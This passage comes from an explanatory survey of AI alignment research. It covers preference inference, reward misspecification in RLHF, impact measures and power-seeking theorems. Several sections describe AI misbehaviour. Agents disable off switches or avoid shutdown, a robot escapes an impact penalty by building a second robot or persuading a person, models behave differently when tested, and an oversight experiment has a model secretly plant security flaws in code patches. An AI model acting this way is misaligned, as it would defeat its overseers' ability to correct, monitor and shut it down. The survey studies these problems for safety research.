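| Picks the highest reward, but gives in to cake at home | cake 0, fruit 1 | cake 0, fruit 1 | Fruit in both places |

A friend might favour the last explanation. In the first, Maria is perfectly rational and wants whatever she does. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational and her rewards are reversed, so the two reversals cancel out. In the third, she has no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann called these three explanations degenerate and showed that they fit every possible policy.

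Their first theorem is more general and has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function, a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given is compatible with both. Maria's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann added that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Maria might have that reward function, since her behaviour doesn't rule it out.

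Watching Maria for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the machine knows her complete policy and can predict everything she does. Ng and Russell had recognized a different ambiguity in 2000. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged, and researchers can remove much of the rest by observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann compared their result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

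### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate explanations come close to this minimum, because a short program can build each one from the policy. The friend's explanation also has to specify when Maria gives in and how strongly she is tempted. If this takes 20 extra bits, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit makes the friend's explanation about a million times less likely than the degenerate ones.

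Only part of this argument is proved. The theorem on degenerate explanations holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating a function. One could invent a language in which the right explanation is the single symbol 0, but choosing that language would require knowing the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjectured that the reasonable explanation is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They supported this by pointing out how messy human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also noted that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that philosophers have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

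Simplicity would be insufficient even if the conjecture were false, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of a program. Every explanation therefore has a mirror image that is about as simple. A machine that accepted the mirror image of the right explanation would work against everything the person wanted.

To choose between them, the machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann called a normative assumption, a premise about a person's rewards or planner that observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption, "People usually choose what is better for them", rules out the anti-rational Maria. Another, "What people regret was probably a mistake", could support the friend's explanation if Maria regrets the cake. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people share assumptions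 of this kind. They hoped that a machine given a few of these assumptions could learn the rest from data. But they doubted that it could simply adopt a person's own account of their rationality, because such accounts change with the person's history and even with the order of the questions.

### What the standard models leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the theorem by fixing the planner in advance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows what a machine can then learn if it observes a person's complete policy. A reward function is partially identifiable if behaviour narrows it down to a set of candidates but not to one.

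If the machine assumes optimal behaviour, it learns which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. A commuter who always takes the train reveals nothing about whether they prefer the bus to walking. Boltzmann-rational behaviour is more informative because people make worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it is. Skalse and Abate proved that this behaviour identifies the reward function closely enough to rank every policy correctly, provided that the model is accurate and the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned. The same holds for a related model in which people trade some reward for variety in their actions.

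The remaining candidates can differ enormously without affecting the person's behaviour. Suppose a reward function adds 90 for entering a room and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the later penalty counts as 90 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel and the room has no effect on what the person does. A machine with a discount factor of 0.89 discounts the penalty to 89, so it gains 1 from each visit. The person's behaviour doesn't limit the size of these amounts. If both are a million times larger, the machine gains a million from each visit and may do nothing but visit rooms.

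A small change in the environment can have the same effect. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 average out to zero. If the first outcome instead has a probability of 0.51, the average is 20. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the learned reward may rank policies in the opposite order from the true reward, except in environments where actions make no difference.

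Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines errors in the behavioural model itself. Some do little harm. For example, if the model is wrong about how often a Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, the inferred reward can still rank all policies correctly. But if the model is slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or beliefs about the environment, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be even roughly right. Such errors are hard to avoid because the standard models assume a constant discount rate, while studies of human behaviour suggest that people's discount rates change with the length of the delay.

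These are worst-case results, as is another by Skalse and Abate. They proved that a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on the unusual case of people who care almost equally about everything. They suggested that ruling out the reward functions of such people might help. They also cited experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors that shrank as the model became more accurate.

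Extra information can remove some of the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that a machine can recover the reward function exactly if researchers already know of some policy with an average reward of zero in every state. This fact about values also has to come from outside the observed behaviour, and it fixes the reward only within an assumed model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the model is wrong, the calculation still gives a definite answer, but it may not be the person's reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes another common assumption, that people's policies stay fixed, by studying people who are still learning.

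### When a small error is small enough

Even a reward function that is nearly right on average may lead to poor actions. This matters for commercial language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. This method makes its own normative assumption, that people tend to choose the answer they would really rate higher.

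Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 equally common answers correctly and overrates the other by 100. Its average error is 0.1. A language model trained to maximize the score may give the overrated answer every time, which raises the average error to 100. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a general bound on the reward model's error in use. The bound multiplies the error on the reward model's training data by a factor that grows as the language model moves away from that data. It also assumes that every answer the language model gives could have appeared in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the question of when a learned reward remains safe to optimize among the field's most important open problems.

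*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more encouraging result for a reward learned in one environment and used in another. The loss from acting on the learned values is at most a constant times the error in those values. But the constant can be large. Other things being equal, it increases tenfold when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and it grows further if the best policy depends on situations that the data rarely cover.

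Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy is only part of what matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, strongly predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but its usefulness for training also depended on whether it came from the same model family as the language model. One remedy, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to retrain the reward model as the language model changes, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the language model's current answers.

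### What language models know about values

Language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Writing is also behaviour, and one could explain all of it by supposing that people consistently describe the opposite of what they want. But people often write about which choices were mistakes and why, so a system that learns to predict text also learns to predict those judgements. Designers who use its predictions as a guide to values make the normative assumption that people's stated judgements are mostly right. The theorem shows that they need some such assumption, but a fairly modest one may be enough to learn a lot about what people value.

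The same success started a dispute about the older verbal argument that human values are too complex to specify. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) separated three problems: getting a machine to understand human values, obtaining an explicit function that people can use to judge outcomes, and getting a machine to care about that function. He accepted that MIRI had never considered understanding the main obstacle, but argued that its researchers had expected the explicit function to be hard to obtain. He said GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, came close to providing one, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's.

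Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, about the film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting it correctly to the part of the machine that pursues them. Barnett did not expect systems like GPT-4 to fail dramatically at such a task, but he left open whether it would be difficult to make a machine care about human values.

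Yudkowsky responded in May 2024 with a note added to his 2007 essay. He said people were misrepresenting the essay as predicting that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He said its example was not an AI, and its point was the complexity of what one would have to get a superintelligence "to want or value". On this view, a language model's good answers show what it knows but not what it would pursue.

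The older texts give each side some support. The published version of MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, warned that a system clever enough to work out people's goals must also be built to pursue them. It compared such a system to people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between understanding goals and pursuing them. But the same passage said that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form was implausible, and it presented learning them as a separate problem. Language models have made that problem look considerably easier, at least for ordinary cases. Barnett also quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who conceded that they had not expected machines to handle language so well so early.

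It is less clear how good the explicit function has to be. Barnett thought Yudkowsky's own essay implied a standard of average human judgement, and that demanding something like coherent extrapolated volition would be unreasonable. But a function that judges ordinary outcomes well can still be unsafe for a powerful machine to maximize, because the machine may find unusual outcomes that the function rates too highly, as in the example of the 1,000 answers.

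Finding out whether a language model pursues the values it describes requires inferring its goals from its behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of tests cannot show this if the model can recognize when people are testing it, because it may behave differently at other times. Similarly, if Maria's colleagues see her only at the office, they cannot tell whether she likes fruit or likes them to see her eating it.

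## Low impact and the choice of a baseline

The informal proposal is that a machine should do its task and change little else. It might then avoid most harm even if nobody can specify everything that people value. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not break the vases in its way, even if nobody told it to avoid them.

The difficulty is related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed in 1969. A program that reasons about an action has to know what the action changes and the much longer list of things it leaves unchanged. Designers of reward functions face a similar list of bad effects to penalize, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that penalizing each one explicitly is impractical. An impact measure is meant to replace the list with one general penalty on how much the agent's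 actions change the world.

### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

*r* − λ × *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the actual state of the world, and *b* is the baseline state with which the designer compares it. The deviation measure *d* is a number for how far apart the two states are, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The formula uses a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not.

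The designer therefore has to choose a baseline and a deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on a task in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. A robot earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and then has nothing left to do for the rest of the 20-step episode. It should leave the vase off the belt.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works for the vase, which began intact. But suppose a second belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make the starting state impossible to restore, so the robot has an incentive to take the dish away before the customer can eat it. Amodei and colleagues' first attempt to penalize change had the same flaw.

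The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks in that world, so a robot that rescues it incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase's condition or position differs from the baseline, and the robot rescues the vase with 18 steps left. The robot earns 50 − 18 = 32 if it keeps the vase safe, but 50 − 4 = 46 if it collects its reward and puts the vase back, so that the two worlds match again after 4 steps. Changing λ does not prevent this behavior, called offsetting, because putting the vase back incurs a smaller penalty at any positive λ, and a large enough λ makes the robot refuse the job altogether.

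*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the world with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot then receives a penalty of 1 for lifting the vase and none for standing still afterwards, so it earns 49. Putting the vase back changes what happens to the vase a second time, which adds another penalty of 1 and reduces the total to 48.

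That last calculation works only if the penalty accounts for future effects. The vase is still intact just after the robot puts it back, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. To fix this, the designer compares two inaction rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline. An inaction rollout is a simulation in which the robot does nothing further.

Omitting the rollouts can leave a harmful action almost unpenalized. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty measures the change in how much reward the agent could collect if it earned 1 for every step it stayed on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever yields a total discounted reward of 250. The penalty for disabling the switch should therefore be 250, but without rollouts it is only 1,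 because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step.

### Three measures of deviation

The reachability of one state from another is γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The unreachability measure is then

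*d* = 1 − (reachability of the baseline from the actual state)

This measure ignores the size of an effect. Suppose the robot can't get to the belt without breaking at least one vase. Any broken vase makes the baseline unreachable, so a route that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as a route that breaks one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. For every possible state *x*, it asks how much harder *x* has become to reach, and averages the losses:

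*d* = average over all *x* of max(reachability of *x* from the baseline − reachability of *x* from the actual state, 0)

Three vases on the floor, each intact or broken, have eight possible arrangements. If we ignore discounting, a robot that has broken nothing can still reach all eight. After it breaks one vase it can reach four, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks all three it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.875. The measure now distinguishes small effects from large ones, though breaking the first vase adds more to the penalty than breaking the other two combined, because every arrangement counts equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states that people care about.

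Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, *Q*(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* and then pursued that function as well as possible. The penalty for *a* is

average over the auxiliary functions of |*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(do nothing)|

The auxiliary functions don't have to describe anything people want, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reasoned that breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves vases, and that an agent that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too, even if nobody can write it down.

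Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains, even in a robot's ability to do what people want. Penalizing gains discourages the robot from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the robot being switched off, hiding from its operators increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues ran a simple Q-learning agent with every combination of baseline and measure, scaling the results from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98 with the vase and 0.8 with the sushi, so the penalties caused the worst failures in those two environments. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent put the vase back. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility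 both scored 0 because the agent took the customer's dish. In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because it treated a box stuck in a corner like any other moved box. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did well in all three environments.

For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ and used the one that did best on a score reflecting the designer's true preferences. A designer who does not know which side effects to expect could not choose λ this way, because they would have no such score.

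Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small environments and changed one design choice at a time. The table shows whether each agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Agent | Avoids wedging a crate | Avoids bumping a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves the vase safe | Lets a pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
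| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The version of relative reachability tested here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted absolute changes. The results therefore support those two choices more than they support measuring goals instead of states. As few as five random auxiliary functions were enough, which fits the idea that actions harming one goal tend to harm many.

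### SafeLife

These grids had dozens of states, whereas SafeLife, a test suite built on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change on their own.

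Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did so the next year. Their agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns earned nothing, and the side-effect score measured how far they ended up from how they would have developed without the agent. The single auxiliary reward came from a neural network trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each view of the grid into one number. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard algorithm, trained without a penalty.

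| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

An agent penalized for differences from the starting state disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in two of the static tasks, but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changed on its own, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

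This was a strong result for 2020, because one arbitrary auxiliary goal protected patterns that nobody had told the agent about. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suspected that the method worked because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, but had not shown this. Their results with four and eight auxiliary functions also surprised them, because more functions had meant fewer side effects in the small grids.

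### Building a second robot

AUP measures what one particular agent could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong argued that an agent can escape such a penalty by building another agent.

His *Appendix* describes a robot that earns reward for standing on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Stepping on any of the glowing squares along the corridor would give the robot the power to teleport, which the designers want to prevent. They use one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot is penalized for moving closer to a glowing square, which makes this reward easier to get, or further away, which makes it harder. It therefore zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest square, and so far the penalty keeps it from gaining the power to teleport.

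But the robot can also build a second robot from materials lying beside it. It stays two moves from a glowing square while it builds, so it incurs no penalty. It then stands still permanently, which is not penalized under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot steps on a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. If the second robot's power would change what the first could achieve, the second robot can help or hinder the first just enough to cancel the change.

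In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) explain that the loophole lets an agent get around limits on gaining abilities, but not limits on losing them. The loophole therefore undermines the part of AUP that was meant to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. They add that an agent could get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

One response is to measure the world instead of the agent's abilities. In 2017 Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed tracking billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A change in any of these facts counts, whichever robot causes it. But this closes the loophole only with the original inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that stands still always matches the baseline, whatever the robot it created is doing. The original baseline, though, gives the robot a reason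 to put the vase back.

Turner accepted that an agent could gain power without the formal measure registering it and called this the main open challenge for impact measures. He thought the problem came from a design choice, and that researchers should be able to define an agent's own power in a way that would capture such gains.

### Gradual and delayed harm

The stepwise baseline includes every past change. Splitting a large change into small ones does not avoid the penalty, since each piece incurs its own. But the total damage has no limit. If each hour of work earns a reward of 2 and does damage that incurs a penalty of 1, the robot keeps working and the damage accumulates.

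An impact penalty can also miss harm that happens too late. AUP's planning agents in the grid tests looked ahead only to the ninth step, so a vase that broke on the tenth would not have been penalized. Krakovna and colleagues used a formula that covers all future steps but gives less weight to later ones. The penalty can also miss harm when doing nothing would be disastrous. In their example, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee now, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

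### Which changes count

Every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so an impact measure depends on how its designer describes the world. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument about a machine whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth. Over a billion years this moves the planets far from where they would have been. If impact means displaced mass, moving the planets has a far greater impact than killing everyone.

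Describing the world in broader terms helps only partly. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that in a chaotic environment almost any movement eventually changes the weather enough to show up even in a coarse description. A machine that predicts such effects accurately will stop acting if λ is large, or accept a hurricane as readily as a shower if λ is small. They suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, so that unpredictable differences would average out, but knew of no working method for doing this.

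They also argued that the designer's choices reintroduce human values. Their example is a chemical plant run by an AI system that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system picks whichever of two reactions releases less waste, even if that waste is toxic and the other reaction releases only oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the measure does not distinguish harmful waste from harmless waste. The designer could choose auxiliary reward functions that do, but would then be specifying values again, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

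The choice of baseline raises the same problem. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Closing the door would offset the effect of opening it, and here people want the robot to offset. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door afterward. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, but also gives the robot at the conveyor belt a reason to put the vase it rescued back on the belt. To tell the two cases apart, a designer has to know that saving the vase was the purpose of the conveyor belt task, while opening the door was only a means of going shopping.

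Even λ is hard to set safely. The usual advice is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent is useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from idle to dangerous.

Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on values but think it is easier to learn than the values themselves. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. A designer can also be cautious and count an act as high-impact if anyone considers it so. Crude indicators may be enough, since anything that made the moon disappear would also affect things people care about more directly. These are good reasons to expect an impact measure to need less information about values than a full reward function does, but the chemical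 plant example shows that it still needs some.

### From side effects to overseers

Parts of the idea have been used elsewhere. Nayebi used a version of AUP as the fourth of his five ranked rewards, and Turner's interest in what an agent could achieve led to the formal definition of power in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the penalty and replaced most of its contents. They wanted weaker models to supervise a stronger one. The strong agent considers several possible actions and gives each a utility *U*. One of them is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. A panel of overseers then scores every action. An overseer can be a small language model, a simple rule or anything else that returns a number. The system takes the action with the highest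 value of

*U*(*a*) − λ × sum over the overseers of |score of *a* − score of the baseline action|

The absolute value remains, so an action pays for looking better than the baseline as well as for looking worse.

The system also adjusts λ as it runs. After each action it receives a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full violation, and adds η × (loss − α) to λ. The designer chooses α, the acceptable rate of violations, and η, the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level overall when one action in 20 is a full violation and the rest are harmless.

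Let *L* be a value of λ high enough that the system always chooses the baseline action, and let λ start at λ<sub>0</sub>. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over the first *T* actions is at most

α + ((*L* − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1)/*T*

If *L* is 3, λ<sub>0</sub> is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/*T*. It allows an excess of 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 1 point after 1,100. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system faces, but it relies on several assumptions:

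- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- The baseline action never causes a loss.
- At least one overseer gives each alternative a different score from the baseline.
- The system learns the true loss after every action.

The last assumption can be relaxed. A bounded delay or random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks over time, but a consistent bias in the reported losses can cause a lasting error. The theorem limits only the average, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

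The proof holds no matter how poor the overseers are. If their scores contain no information about harm, violations raise λ until the system falls back on the baseline often enough to meet the target. Better overseers let the system do more useful work at the same violation rate.

The first experiment used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort, and the one written with the least effort served as the baseline. Half the time, Sonnet had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the patch and four random files from the project.

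| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A system that ignored them and chose at random, taking the most thorough patch 9.1 percent of the time and the baseline otherwise, would also have a 5 percent rate of flawed patches and would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. The overseers raised that to 14.3 percent, or two or three extra problems out of 300.

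They helped more in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing rewards. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unconstrained agent committed violations on 21.5 percent of steps and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward was 55.5, whereas the equivalent coin toss would have earned about 46. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent, slightly above the target, and the reward fell to 39.5. In *Pendragon Rising*, with a target of 10 percent, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent and the agent kept 76 percent of the unconstrained reward.

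This penalty is hard to call a measure of impact, because it compares evaluations of actions, and those evaluations need not concern how much an action changes the world. The baseline has also changed. In the games, it was the action with the fewest ethical violations, as counted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so human values were part of its definition. On the software problems, four ways of choosing the baseline all produced violation rates close to the 10 percent target, between 9.8 and 11.1 percent, because λ adjusted to each.

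The reported loss makes this possible, but the original proposal was meant to work without one. AUP was supposed to protect the vase even if nobody had thought of vases. In the newer system, someone has to decide in advance that a broken vase is a violation and report each one. If nobody does, λ falls after every breakage, and the robot becomes less cautious.

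## Power-seeking: from thesis to theorem

Most of the proposals discussed so far assume that a capable agent will resist shutdown and gain power unless its designers prevent it. Soares and colleagues argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, and attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability partly to stop agents from escaping shutdown. Although this assumption is a claim about danger rather than a proposal for avoiding it, it was also first stated informally, and several researchers have tried to turn it into a theorem.

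In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent machine would want to survive, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions and called the thesis instrumental convergence. In his example, a machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi could often use unlimited resources and would have a reason to eliminate threats. People might be both a resource and a threat. Bostrom called such subgoals convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals in many situations. He inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

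### Useful, pursued, catastrophic

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects that inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take, and he might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent can want something without wanting it at any price. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for danger therefore involves three separate claims:

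- **Usefulness:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to seek power, given its costs and their other goals.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** they are likely to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The claim that power is useful is almost true by definition if "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Gallow remarks that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard them. Predictions of catastrophe therefore depend on the third claim.

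### Power as average attainable value

Critics had dismissed the whole worry as a projection of human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered by asking what follows from the structure of a Markov decision process alone. They defined the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

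power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of (highest attainable value from *s* − reward at *s*)

The formula subtracts the reward at *s* because the agent is already there and cannot change that reward. The factor in front, which depends on the discount factor γ, keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the office robot will spend the rest of its existence in one of four states: switched off, or parked in the lobby, the kitchen or the storeroom. It is so patient that only this final state matters. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is already off can collect only the reward for being off, which averages 0.5. A robot that can still choose among the three parking places collects the highest of three random numbers, which averages 0.75. Its power is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5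 for the robot that is off.

These figures depend on the choice of reward functions. If every chosen function gives reward only for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that does not depend on one particular choice.

### Counting reward functions

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the robot's four final states, one to each, in 24 ways. The off state gets the 4 in six of these, so shutting down is best in a quarter of the assignments and staying on is best in the other three quarters.

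Swapping rewards gives the same answer without listing all 24 orderings. The table starts with an ordering that favours shutdown, then swaps the reward for being off with each of the others in turn.

| Ordering | Off | Lobby | Kitchen | Storeroom | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| Swap off and lobby | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Lobby |
| Swap off and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Kitchen |
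| Swap off and storeroom | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Storeroom |

Swaps turn each ordering that favours shutdown into three that favour staying on, and no two swaps produce the same ordering. The six orderings that favour shutdown therefore yield all 18 others.

Turner and colleagues generalized the swapping argument to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Suppose one choice leads to a set of possible long-run futures, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many possible futures, so the theorem implies that most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

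In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while turning the other way leaves thousands of endings reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real score. The same theory suggests that most reward functions favour leaving a vase unbroken for now, because breaking it removes options.

### What the theorem does not say

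The theorem establishes a version of the pursuit claim for shutdown, but only for optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds. Turner and colleagues stated that it does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They only conjectured that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they did not know when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

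The robot's patience matters a great deal. If it cares only about its next state, which can be either off or in the lobby, the two are equally likely to have the higher reward, because the futures that the lobby leaves open make no difference.

Optimal agents also don't always seek power in the formal sense. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a route that keeps three end states available and a route that keeps only two of them. With random rewards, the wider route has a power of 3/4 and the narrower one 2/3. But the wider route is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the extra end state is the best one.

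"Most" here refers to the number of rearrangements of rewards, regardless of how likely a designer is to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but thought it might be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Beyond optimal policies

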